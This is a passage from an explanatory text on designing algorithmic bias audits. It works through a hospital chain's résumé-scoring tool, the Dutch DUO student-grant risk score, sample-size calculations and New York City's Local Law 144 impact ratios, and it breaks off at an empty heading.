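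Later studies of child welfare tools have gone beyond comparing decisions. For *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, in which teams of social workers could consult a similar score for some reported families but not for others. The teams investigated the same share of families with or without access to the score, but hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in the group with access. The teams did not just investigate the families with the highest scores. Notes of their discussions suggest that the tool helped them see a family's history quickly and focus more on what had changed. An audit that checked only whether the score predicted foster care would have missed the reduction in hospital admissions. For legal and practical reasons, the trial could not include decisions made by the score alone, so the finding that teams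 with the score would outperform the score alone rests on statistical estimates.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of caseworkers discussing 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. The team could see a score for some of the reports. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, discounted those in the middle, and changed a decision because of a high score only twice. These meetings took place soon after the county introduced the tool. The results are compatible with Grimon and Mills's trial, because a tool can redirect a discussion without anyone saying they have changed their mind.

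People may follow hiring software much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose job candidates with simulated AI advice. According to the trade publication HR Dive, participants who received neutral advice or none chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. Those who received moderately biased advice showed the same preference as the AI, and those who received severely biased advice were only slightly less biased than the AI. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that participants selected the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. The researchers argue in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that rules requiring human involvement do not adequately address this influence. The participants were not HR professionals, though, and recruiters may behave differently when they have to work with the person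 they hire.

Auditors therefore have to measure how people use a tool. Researchers studying bail decisions have done this by randomising whether judges see a risk score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports one such trial, in which judges often disagreed with the score whether or not they had seen it, and the score tended to be harsher than the judges. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a trial in Utah to compare judges alone, judges with the score and the score alone. The hospital chain could run a similar trial by having recruiters read every résumé without a score for a random selection of vacancies.

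The chain can take little reassurance from the Allegheny result in the meantime. Child welfare workers could overrule a low score as well as a high one, but the chain's recruiters never see applicants below the cut-off, so they can overrule the tool only by turning down carers it has passed.

### The surrounding institutions

Some causes lie outside both the software and the decisions people make with it. Pruss attributes the judges' behaviour to three problems that a more accurate score would not have solved: counties had different customs about pre-sentence reports, the commission changed the tool after years of opposition, and communication with judges was poor. In Philadelphia and Allegheny counties, the reports contained information that judges could get by talking to the defendant.

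AI can also affect hiring before anyone scores a résumé. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals for *Resume-ing Control*. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but generative AI was already helping to define job qualifications, create criteria for judging interviews and summarise conversations with candidates. Many felt compelled to use it because managers demanded it or applicants were using AI. The findings rely on the recruiters' recollections, and three withheld details because of company policy.

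This could undermine the hospital chain's audit. Suppose a recruiter asks a chatbot to write the requirements for nursing assistants, and the chatbot adds "continuous recent employment". The two nurse managers who judge which applicants are qualified might apply that requirement and exclude most carers with an employment gap. The auditor would then compare scores only among the remaining applicants, and the tool could pass. To notice the problem, the auditor would have to ask where the requirements came from.

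Audits can have even wider boundaries. Some laws require audits of a whole organisation, and some harms arise only when several systems act together, for instance if every hospital in a region buys the same tool.

### Audits of how the parts fit together

Davis and colleagues use the name "system integration audits" for audits of how a system's parts fit together. They found the 58 documents in their August 2026 review among 4,259, about a third of which were duplicates, and they identify three sites where such audits take place:

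- **Between components of one system.** An auditor checks, for example, whether patient records reach a diagnostic model in the right format. In the résumé tool, the equivalent is whether the software that extracts employment dates passes them to the model correctly.
- **Between a system and its environment.** This covers how doctors use a diagnostic tool's advice, or how recruiters use a score.
- **Between two or more AI systems.** A general-purpose language model might summarise résumés for the vendor's scoring model, so that an omission by the first lowers the score from the second.

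The review provides little evidence that wider audits work better in practice, because 65.5% of the documents propose a method instead of applying an existing one. Only 12.1% concern hiring, compared with 34.5% for health care. The documents mention 33 qualities to assess, most often technical performance. Qualities specific to integration are rare: compatibility between parts appears in 10.3% of documents, completeness in 8.6%, and oversight, meaning clear authority over decisions, in 6.9%. When an audit involved several AI systems, the company that supplied the general-purpose model and the company that built on it seldom worked together to trace a fault from one system to the other. The searches date from November 2024 and concentrated on academic databases, so the review may miss newer work and audits by campaign groups.

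### What a wide boundary costs

Access becomes harder as the boundary of the audited system widens, because different organisations hold the evidence. Only about a quarter of the 58 documents discuss involving outside vendors. In an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, partners had supplied some of the data and models, which limited what the company and its auditors could examine. Access problems were also one reason the Pymetrics auditors covered a single product.

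Wider audits take more time and money. Surati and colleagues messaged 560 people on LinkedIn and got 19 interviews that way. Grimon and Mills had to link child welfare records to hospital data from across a state. By contrast, an auditor with black-box access can run thousands of paired résumés through a model cheaply, which may help explain why so many measures test only the model.

A broad finding can also leave nobody responsible. If an auditor blames the hospital chain's "hiring culture", the head of recruitment can blame the board's policies, and the board can blame the vendor. Pruss's findings would require action by the commission, county courts, probation departments and possibly the legislature, none of which controls all the causes. Legislators sometimes leave the scope of an audit unclear. Cen and Alur note that the rules for New York City's hiring law do not specify whether an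 audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it.

For the hospital chain, the audit could sensibly cover both the product and the recruiters' decisions. The evidence on how people use scores is too mixed to justify leaving the recruiters out, and the head of recruitment has authority over both the cut-off and the staff. A few interviews about where the job requirements came from would be worthwhile, since their origin could invalidate the main test. A study of the chain's staffing budget would need to be addressed to someone else and should probably be a separate audit.

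### Stand-ins for closed products

Auditors who cannot access a product sometimes test a substitute, such as OpenCV in place of Proctorio or an imitation of Amazon's Rufus. A substitute can show that a fault is plausible, but the company can answer that its product has safeguards or data that the substitute lacks.

The choice of substitute also affects the result. In Keita and colleagues' experiment, the male name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that played a senior HR expert. An auditor who used a single model to represent an employer's system could have found that these details raised the estimate or that they did not.

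Gillani and Baig (2026) made such extrapolations testable in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* They asked six small open-weight models, which anyone can download, and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to choose among fictional doctors. Raising a doctor's patient rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased the chance of a recommendation by 31.4 percentage points, and a female name increased it by 2.5 points. Gillani and Baig lacked the access to run the full test on the most advanced models, so they tried four Claude models on 50 of the 3,024 sets of doctors, through a coding tool with different settings. They kept these answers out of the main results and used them to forecast the models' choices on all 3,024 sets. They archived the forecasts before any full test so that the forecasts can be checked against a later run.

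An outside auditor of the hospital chain's tool could do something similar if the vendor had built it on a public language model. The specification would have to name the public model as the target and list what it lacks, such as the vendor's instructions and the chain's cut-off. If the auditor could also get a few dozen of the tool's real scores, perhaps from applicants who requested their own data, comparing them with the public model's scores would give some idea of how far the results apply to the tool.

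### When the target changes

An audit of a specific version becomes less useful as the system changes. Cheng and colleagues' figures for Allegheny County all come from the first version of the score, which the county replaced in November 2018, more than three years before the study appeared. The second version used birth records instead of public assistance records, so the racial gap in its scores could be larger or smaller.

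Changes can also come from a supplier. Davis and colleagues cite research that maps AI supply chains as networks and measures how a change to one company's model affects the products built on it. They also describe the Argentine financial company Belo, which lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, disrupting more than 60 accounts. Such a company may have to switch to another model quickly, and any earlier audit would then describe a system it no longer runs.

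Some laws require a new audit after a fixed period, and others require one when the system changes. New York City requires an audit no more than a year before a hiring tool is used, while the EU's AI Act will require a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification. A yearly deadline is easy to enforce, but a vendor could replace the model a week after the audit without immediately needing another. A rule based on modifications avoids this problem, as long as someone other than the vendor can tell when a change is substantial.

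Auditors can make an audit easier to repeat by fixing the test in advance. Gillani and Baig settled their questions and analysis before collecting the main data, so anyone can run the same test on a new model with a single command and confirm or revoke the earlier verdict. Black-box tests are well suited to repetition because they still work after a vendor redesigns the model, as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form.

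Rerunning the paired-résumé test does not show whether recruiters' use of the tool has changed. After a year, they may trust it more or have stopped looking at it. The hospital chain's specification could therefore list the events that end the audit's validity: a new version of the model, a different cut-off, use for another type of job, or a change in what recruiters see on their screens. A new version calls for repeating the test, and a change to the screens calls for examining the recruiters' decisions again.

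## Specifying who is affected

The hospital chain's brief defines the affected people as applicants who spent a year or more out of work caring for a child or relative. An auditor could instead have compared men with women, or Black women with everyone else. The auditor could also have used software to search for the applicants who do worst, or asked rejected applicants how they would describe themselves. These choices can lead to different verdicts on the same tool.

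### Legal categories and their intersections

Auditors can take their list of groups from anti-discrimination law. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) lists the main protected characteristics in the EU as race and ethnicity, sex and gender, religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation, nationality, and marital or family status. A finding about one of these groups can support a legal claim, and auditors who use the same categories can compare their results.

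The law also covers indirect discrimination, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice found indirect discrimination in pension rules that treated part-time workers differently, because women made up more than 80% of part-time workers in Spain. If most applicants with a caring gap are women, a lawyer could make a similar argument about the hospital chain's tool. But an audit that only compared men with women might miss the problem. If one woman in ten has a gap, and the tool cuts those women's chances by 20 percentage points, the average for all women falls by only two points.

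Comparing groups by one category at a time can miss gaps that appear when categories are combined. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the tool advances 60 Black men, 40 Black women, 40 white men and 60 white women. Men and women advance at the same rate, 50%, and so do Black and white applicants. The gap appears only when the four groups are compared separately. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Two genders and six racial or ethnic groups make 12 combinations, and adding three age bands makes 36, each with far fewer people in it.

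### Groups found statistically

Auditors who do not know which groups to compare, or cannot get data on them, can have software look for groups. Holstege and colleagues tried this on a risk score that DUO, the Dutch agency responsible for student grants, used from 2012 to 2023. The grant was for students who lived away from their parents, and the score helped DUO decide whose address to check. It came from a simple formula:

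risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance from parents + adjustment)

Younger students and those who lived near their parents generally got more points. These points were multiplied by an education factor, which ran from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for those at the lower vocational levels. A student aged 21 or 22 whose parents lived five to ten kilometres away got 55 points. Without any other adjustment, this student would score 66 ("high risk") in lower vocational education and 44 ("medium risk") at university.

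The formula DUO used to score students did not include ethnicity or origin. Nevertheless, in 2024 the Dutch education minister apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background (those born outside Europe or with at least one parent born there). By then DUO had scored more than 350,000 students. The government set aside €61 million for compensation.

The non-profit organisation Algorithm Audit had already examined the score in 2023 using figures on students' origins from the national statistics office. Holstege and colleagues wanted to know whether software could have found the affected students without those figures. They took the 248,649 students who received the grant in 2014 and removed 34,050 whose risk category was unknown, for instance because DUO did not know how far away their parents lived. They measured whether the formula had labelled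 a student high or very high risk. They could not measure whether the student had broken the rules, because DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 cases.

The method works as follows:

1. The software puts all the students in one cluster.
2. It picks the cluster in which the high-risk label varies most, and splits it in two according to education, age and distance from parents.
3. It keeps the split if neither half is too small and at least one half has a rate of high-risk labels as high as the original cluster's.
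4. It repeats the process until no acceptable split remains.

The researchers ran this on 80% of the students and tested the resulting clusters on the other 20%. They needed the second sample because software that searches for differences will find some by chance in almost any dataset.

| Cluster | Students | Typical members | Labelled high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
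| 1 | 56,354 | University students, usually far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 123,203 | Mainly students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 35,042 | Disproportionately vocational students who lived near their parents | 50% | 41% |

The last column uses the statistics office's figures, which the researchers added later to check the clusters. They had no record of any individual's origin, so they estimated each share from averages for 160 combinations of education, age and distance. A second analysis of students from 2019 produced two clusters with a similar pattern. The formula labelled 46% of the students in one cluster and 17% in the other as high risk.

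The match with migration background is less impressive than it looks, because the software sorted students by the same three characteristics that determined most of the score. Its clusters were bound to reflect something like the formula, and anyone who had read the formula could have predicted that vocational students living near their parents would fare worst. Linking this pattern to migration background required outside data, or at least knowledge of where different groups of students tend to live and study. An estimated 59% of the third cluster had a Dutch or other European background, which makes the cluster a poor substitute for the group that suffered discrimination. Holstege and colleagues accept that their tool cannot establish unlawful discrimination and offer it as a starting point for human experts. The tool would probably be more useful where auditors cannot read the rules, as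 with a vendor's secret scoring model.

### People who never use the system

All these groups consist of people whom a system scores, but a system can also affect people who have no score or account. One of the four scenarios in *Queering the Audits* concerned data annotators, who label hateful posts so that developers can train moderation software. Testing the finished software would not reveal how this work affects them. Participants pointed out that queer annotators spend their working days reading abuse aimed at people like themselves, often under confidentiality agreements that cut them off from support. In countries that criminalise homosexuality, they cannot safely complain.

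The hospital chain's tool also affects people who never apply for a job there. A relative may depend on the wage a rejected carer would have earned, and patients may wait longer if a ward stays short of staff. Two planning tools help auditors think of such people before testing starts.

ORCAA, the consultancy that audited HireVue, uses an ethical matrix, a table of stakeholders against their concerns. It builds on a framework by the bioethicist Ben Mepham, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*. In the edition published by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, anybody the system affects counts as a stakeholder, and subgroups with different concerns get separate rows. For facial recognition, these might be people with lighter and darker skin. *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a slide presentation, sets out four steps:

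1. List the stakeholder groups inside and outside the organisation.
2. Ask them for concrete legal or ethical concerns about the system.
3. Colour the cells to mark the most serious risks, and weigh the trade-offs between them.
4. Devise statistical tests and remedies for the key risks.

ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, said in a statement to the US Senate that the matrix breaks the question of how a system could fail into specific concerns that auditors can monitor. Each matrix covers one use of a system. ORCAA gives the example of a risk score for type 2 diabetes, which a doctor could use to keep a patient well and an employer could use as a pretext not to hire her.

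A small matrix for the hospital chain might look like this, although a real auditor would consult the people in each row before setting priorities.

| Stakeholders | Wrongful rejection | Privacy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a caring gap | High: the tool may mark down the gap | Medium: explaining the gap can reveal a relative's illness | High: they never learn why they failed |
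| Applicants with a gap due to illness | High: the tool may mark down this gap too | High: explaining the gap reveals their own health | High: they cannot tell whether the gap counted |
| Relatives in an applicant's care | Medium: the household loses a wage | Medium: a résumé may mention their condition | Low |
| Recruiters | Medium: good applicants never reach them | Low | Medium: they cannot answer applicants' questions |
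| Patients | Medium: wards stay short of staff | Low | Low |

The second row shows a flaw in the original brief. The auditor planned to compare applicants who have a caring gap with all other applicants, which would include people who took time off through illness. If the tool marks down every gap, those people would lower the comparison group's success rate and make the carers' disadvantage look smaller. The comparison group should instead be applicants with no gap of a year or more.

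Brown, Davidovic and Hasan (2021), in *The algorithm audit*, designed a different matrix, which connects people's interests to features of the system that an auditor can test. The auditor first describes the context, including who uses the system's output and how, and lists every stakeholder interest that the system might plausibly threaten. The auditor then scores the system on 13 metrics, including societal bias, accuracy, data security and transparency about data use, and judges how badly a poor score on each metric would threaten each interest. These judgements form the "relevancy matrix". Pairs of interest and metric with a poor score and high relevance need attention.

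Their example is software that grades students' essays. Societal bias has low relevance to a student's privacy but high relevance to the student's interest in non-discrimination. Transparency about data use is highly relevant to privacy and has medium relevance to non-discrimination, because the vendor might update the software with students' essays and compound an existing bias. For the hospital chain's carers, societal bias would matter a great deal. So would stability, since a trivial change to a résumé's date format should not change its score.

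One team can score the system while another judges relevance, so that a bad test result does not influence the view of what matters. But Brown and colleagues call their method a sketch, and it lacks standard scoring rules. A single bias score for the whole tool could also hide which applicants lose out. Brown and colleagues advise auditors to look for subgroups within each type of stakeholder, such as students of colour, but both matrices still depend on someone thinking to include the right rows.

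### Groups that define themselves

Affected people can propose the rows and say what counts as harm. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four one-hour workshops with 22 public school educators on the Hawaiian island of O'ahu, where schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. The educators raised five concerns about how generative AI represents that culture: errors, superficial references, Western versions of history, a lack of diversity, and a tendency to treat a living culture as a thing of the past. One had noticed ChatGPT mixing up two traditional stories about the demigod Māui. Others objected that all the children in AI-generated pictures of a Hawaiian classroom seemed to be Polynesian, a problem that an auditor who only counted Hawaiian faces might have missed.

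Most of the educators disliked an AI-written maths problem about picking pineapples, a fruit they associated with stereotypes and colonisation, but some saw no bias in it. Some in the same workshop had never heard of the traditional bamboo stamp in another example. Zhao and colleagues recommend recording disagreements instead of averaging them away, and giving more weight to people with closer ties to the culture, which requires someone to judge how close those ties are. When the educators discussed who should run an auditing tool, one workshop preferred state education officials, another wanted no government involvement and a third favoured leaving it to each school.

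Advocates of such audits often argue that affected people and ordinary users find harms that experts miss. In *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad et al., 2026), crowdworkers assessed descriptions of public-sector systems. In *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang et al., 2025), students looked for harmful images generated by Stable Diffusion.

| Study | Participants | Task | Limits on generalising |
|---|---|---|---|
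| *Queering the Audits* | 16 queer conference attendees with technical backgrounds in AI | 30 minutes' analysis of one of four types of system | No specific product; shared worksheets may have led groups to similar answers |
| Zhao and colleagues | 22 educators from two elementary schools | Discuss AI outputs and design auditing tools | Volunteers on one island, nearly all of whom had used AI |
| Jackson and colleagues | 110 crowdworkers | Assess up to three of 13 scenarios | Many had no personal stake; a worked example about a social worker may have primed them |
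| Deng and colleagues | 45 students at one American university | 40 minutes' testing of an image generator | Students only; one type of AI |

Participants did find problems. A student from Pakistan thought the pictures of "Pakistani people" were fine until comparing them with pictures of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Ten industry practitioners who reviewed the students' work found it useful. The participants in *Queering the Audits* traced harms in all four systems to decisions made before any model existed, such as who had defined "sexually explicit" for a moderation system. Testing outputs would not lead them to ask who had set that definition, although the worksheet did prompt them to ask who had decided that the problem needed solving.

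None of the four studies included an expert audit of the same system for comparison, so none can show that experts would have missed these harms. *Queering the Audits* says so explicitly. The design of Jackson and colleagues' study ruled out such a finding, because participants chose affected groups from a list of protected identities and the researchers compared the choices with their own answers. If a participant had chosen a group that the researchers had overlooked, the choice would have counted as a mistake.

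By that standard, the crowdworkers found an average of 51.6% of the expected groups in each scenario. They made at least 86% of the expected mentions for race and for national origin, but only 50% for gender, 43% for age and 29% for parental status. A similar crowd might easily overlook the hospital chain's carers. Deng and colleagues' students also focused on familiar categories. Race or gender made up 69% of their labels for affected groups, and no report combined sexual orientation with age, or education with disability.

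A larger crowd asked to confirm the reports may not recognise harms to minorities. Deng and colleagues had 84 crowdworkers check the students' reports, and on average 80% understood why the reporter considered a picture harmful. But in a few cases the whole research team understood the harm and most of the crowdworkers did not. The researchers suspect that these reporters belonged to minorities with few members among the crowdworkers. Auditors should therefore be slow to discard a report just because most people do not recognise the harm.

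These studies support using community audits to suggest groups and harms for the auditor to test. They give much weaker support for treating an absence of complaints as evidence that a system is safe, or for treating general users as representative of a particular community.

### How many people each group needs

Every group in a specification needs enough people for a meaningful test. Suppose the hospital chain's tool advances 50% of qualified applicants without a gap and 40% of those with a caring gap. The second rate is exactly four fifths of the first, the borderline under the American rule of thumb. With 100 applicants in each group, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is:

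√(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.07

Here 0.45 is the success rate for both groups together. The gap of 0.10 is about 1.4 standard errors, below the 1.96 required at the usual 5% significance level. If the tool treated both groups equally, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, the auditor needs this many people in each group:

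n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.10² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With only 100 people per group, the chance of detection is about 30%, so a non-significant result is very little evidence of whether the tool is fair.

Ten groups of 385 come to 3,850 people, which is too few if the auditor compares nine groups with the tenth, because each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the allowed 5% chance of a false alarm by the number of comparisons, which raises the requirement to about 640 people per group, or 6,400 in all. Holstege and colleagues used this correction for DUO. In their simulations, it kept false alarms at or below 5% but made the software miss more real differences.

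The hospital chain receives thousands of applications, but few of them may come from carers. Two nurse managers have to judge each applicant, so one comparison with 385 qualified people on each side requires at least 1,540 readings, plus those of the applicants they find unqualified. The auditor could combine several rounds of vacancies if the tool does not change between them. For very small groups, it makes more sense to change the dates on a résumé and compare the scores, or to interview applicants, than to calculate a success rate from a dozen people.

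In a large sample, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. In the test sample of 42,920 Dutch students, the second cluster's rate of high-risk labels differed from everyone else's by less than two percentage points, yet the difference was highly statistically significant. The specification should therefore state the smallest gap that would matter, and the auditor should choose only as many groups as the data can support.

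### Privacy and the burden on communities

Defining groups more precisely requires more personal information. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, places special restrictions on collecting data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not on age or gender. An auditor may therefore find it much easier to compare men with women than to compare ethnic groups. Many hiring audits also lack demographic data for some applicants. The AI Act allows an exception where sensitive data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but Holstege and colleagues noted in 2025 that lawyers were still unsure how the two laws interact.

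The Dutch statistics office offered a partial solution by calculating the figures on students' origins in a secure environment, rounding them to the nearest ten and publishing nothing on groups of fewer than ten people. The auditors never saw an individual's origin, so they could not check directly whether the students DUO had flagged within each cluster were the ones with a migration background. Leaving out the smallest intersections protects the people in them, but it also means that an audit cannot help them.

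Community audits also raise the question of who controls what participants contribute. Some educators in Hawai'i were reluctant to put their Hawaiian-language teaching materials online because others might misuse them. They wanted to judge an AI system's sources partly by who had taught the author, but an archive that recorded this would take the community a great deal of work to build and maintain. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the community keep the archive on its own systems, so that companies cannot train models on it without giving anything back.

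Auditing can take participants considerable effort. Students in Deng and colleagues' study tried an average of five sets of prompts for every report they submitted, so payment per report would have ignored most of their work. The researchers chose students partly to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an early version of the tool, though this left less evidence about how those communities would use it. Companies may benefit more than participants, because affected people rarely have power over remedies.

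The hospital chain could keep the burden small by paying a few carers and a few people who have been off work through illness to review the matrix before testing begins. The auditor could then run the tests on applications the chain already holds, so nobody has to relive a rejection to prove it happened.

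## Measuring the harm, and what New York City's hiring audits show

Nobody can directly observe whether an applicant deserved an interview. The hospital chain's auditor therefore takes the applicants whom two nurse managers judge qualified and measures the share who are above the cut-off. This measure is useful only if it falls when qualified carers lose interviews.

### How a stand-in can fail

Social scientists use the word "construct" for something they cannot observe directly, such as creditworthiness or suitability for a job. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) applies this idea to computer systems. A measure of a construct is reliable if it gives similar results when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. If two nurse managers both distrust career breaks, they will agree with each other about job applicants and make the same judgements next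 month, so their ratings will be reliable even though they are not valid.

Repeating a measurement does not reveal this kind of error. To check validity, the auditor can look for parts of the construct that the measure omits, compare the results with another measure of the same thing, or test whether the results predict the outcomes they should. For instance, nursing assistants whom the managers rated highly should later do well in the job.

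A well-known failure of validity comes from health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in a 2019 paper in *Science*, examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had poorer access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the proportion of extra-help recipients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

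The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an audit that used cost as its measure would have found little wrong. The researchers discovered the problem because they also had medical records and used them to count each patient's chronic illnesses. Like cost, this count is a proxy for need. People who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses, so the count probably understates how much care they need, but it is a closer proxy than cost.

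### When nobody agrees on the right answer

Obermeyer and colleagues could check the software against a better measure. *Context and Symmetry in Auditing*, by Harvey, Moss and colleagues (2026), examines motion capture, where researchers dispute the ground truth, the verified facts an auditor uses to judge a system's output. Studios use motion capture to turn an actor's movements into animation. Cameras track reflective markers on a tight suit, and software infers the position of the skeleton underneath. Developers built such systems largely on data from a few thin male cadavers, so the software may work less well for other bodies.

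This is hard to test because there is no agreed way to measure a body segment. Forearm length could mean the length of either of the forearm's two bones, which nobody can see in a living person. It could also mean the distance between two points on the skin, which changes with the arm's position and the soft tissue beneath.

Harvey and colleagues measured 24 people at New York University with 24 infrared cameras and 41 markers per person, then measured 12 of them again about a month later. They also used a tape measure. They followed the principle of symmetry from the sociology of science, which requires researchers to analyse rival accounts in the same way, as if either could be true. A conventional test would have treated the tape as correct and counted every difference as an error in the software. Before comparing the results, Harvey and colleagues wrote down how each method came to be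 accepted and what it assumes about bodies.

The relationship between the two sets of measurements was mostly consistent across body sizes, and the researchers detected no difference by sex. But the two methods diverged more for taller people and people with narrow shoulders. The software may handle narrow shoulders badly, or the tape may be sensitive to how people stand. The results do not show which explanation is right, but they give a later auditor two specific things to check.

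This approach cannot produce a verdict on its own, and Harvey and colleagues accept that an audit designed to confirm a fault may still need a more explicit ground truth. With only 24 participants, the study could easily have missed real differences. The researchers were also inexperienced operators, so some of the discrepancies may reflect where they placed the markers. Both methods assume that people have standard body landmarks, so an error from that assumption could affect both and go unnoticed.

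The hospital chain's auditor could use the same approach for the disputed question of who is qualified, adding a practical skills test as a second measure alongside the nurse managers' opinions. If the managers rejected many carers who passed the test, the auditor would have to consider both that the managers might be prejudiced and that the test might overlook something important, such as a lapsed certificate.

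Auditors can also avoid the question of who deserved to succeed by testing for parity, which means comparing how often each group succeeds. Parity tests are cheap and need no ground truth, but a tool that picked applicants at random would do well on them.

### A test fixed by law

New York City wrote a parity test into law with *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which it began to enforce in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), this was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers may not use a covered hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The law and the rule that implements it settle most parts of the audit specification in advance.

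| Part | What the law and rule specify |
|---|---|
| Target | A tool that scores, classifies or recommends candidates, if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions |
| Harm | Disparate impact, meaning that some groups succeed less often than others |
| Affected people | Groups defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these |
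| Measure | The impact ratio |
| Criterion | None |
| Intended change | The employer publishes a summary and notifies candidates, but does not have to alter the tool or stop using it |

The impact ratio compares each group with the most successful one:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

The selection rate is the number of people in a group who advance, divided by the number who applied. In the city's example, a tool advances 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is about 0.98. For tools that give scores without selecting anyone, the auditor instead uses the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

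Readers of these audits usually compare the ratios with the four-fifths rule, under which federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) stress in *Auditing the Audits* that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination.

Local Law 144 does not adopt even this threshold. The rule's second sample audit covers a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median, which gives the women a ratio of 0.33. The imaginary employer could publish this result and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although an applicant might still sue under other discrimination laws.

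### What the formula leaves out

The required categories do not include age, disability or pregnancy. Auditors may add them, because the law says that an audit shall "include but not be limited to" the listed groups. Yet nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues reviewed covered only the required categories. They also summarise a study of the law by Groves and colleagues, who found in the public comments on the draft rules that industry lobbying had helped to keep these other characteristics out of the requirements.

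The penalty on the hospital chain's carers would also be hard to detect in such an audit, because it affects one woman in ten and barely changes the average for all women. If 50% of men and 48% of women advance, the impact ratio is 0.96, which looks reassuring.

An auditor can omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's first example, which covers 2,571 applicants, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8. Seven of the 17 advance, which makes their ratio 0.789. Because they are less than 1% of the sample, the auditor could leave out their ratio, provided the summary gave a reason and still reported the group's size and selection rate. This is statistically defensible, since one more successful applicant would raise the ratio to 0.90. But the exemption often applies to the same groups. Gerchick and colleagues found that published audits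 frequently had no ratios for Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, Native American and Alaska Native applicants.

The scoring rate has a different flaw. It counts applicants who score above the median, but few employers use the median as their cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the hospital chain and the median score is 60. Fifty men and fifty women score above 60, so the impact ratio is 1.00. But the chain interviews only the 20 men and 8 women who score above 80. At that cut-off, the women's impact ratio is 8 ÷ 20, or 0.40.

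The median can also exaggerate a problem. If the chain turned away only the lowest few scorers, hardly anyone might lose an interview because of a wide gap in the middle of the range. Before the city adopted the rule, the auditing firm Holistic AI warned in a comment posted on the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* that the metric could be misleading when scores cluster around two values. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors measure disparities across the whole range of scores and explain what thresholds employers use.

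### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and the required calculations leave those applicants out. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The ratio for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.50, or 0.84, which is above four fifths. Suppose the tool also assesses 40 people of unknown sex and advances 10 of them. If all 40 were women, the ratio including them would be about 0.74, which is below four fifths.

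| Who the 40 unknown applicants are | Men advancing | Women advancing | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 50 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.84 |
| The 10 who advanced are men, the other 30 are women | 60 of 110 | 42 of 130 | 0.59 |
| 20 men and 20 women, with 5 of each advancing | 55 of 120 | 47 of 120 | 0.85 |
| The 10 who advanced are women, the other 30 are men | 50 of 130 | 52 of 110 | 1.23 |

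Both extremes are unlikely, but without more information the auditor cannot say whether women do worse than men, let alone whether the gap passes the four-fifths rule. The published summary must state how many people were in the unknown category. It does not have to state how many of them advanced, which would help readers narrow the range.

Gerchick and colleagues used a simpler version of this calculation on real audits. They assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to a single group and held the other groups' rates constant. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants advance and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between:

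s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

In the example, the lowest rate for women is 42 ÷ 140, or 0.30, which gives an impact ratio of 0.60. This ratio is slightly higher than the 0.59 in the table because the formula counts none of the unknown applicants as men.

Missing data affected 83% of the audits studied, and several audits had no demographic details for most applicants. Of the impact ratios for which bounds could be calculated, 70% could have been below 0.8. That figure falls to 28% if the unknown applicants are assumed to have the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones. Many of the published ratios therefore can't rule out a true ratio below 0.8, but this does not show that the tools discriminate.

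### What employers published

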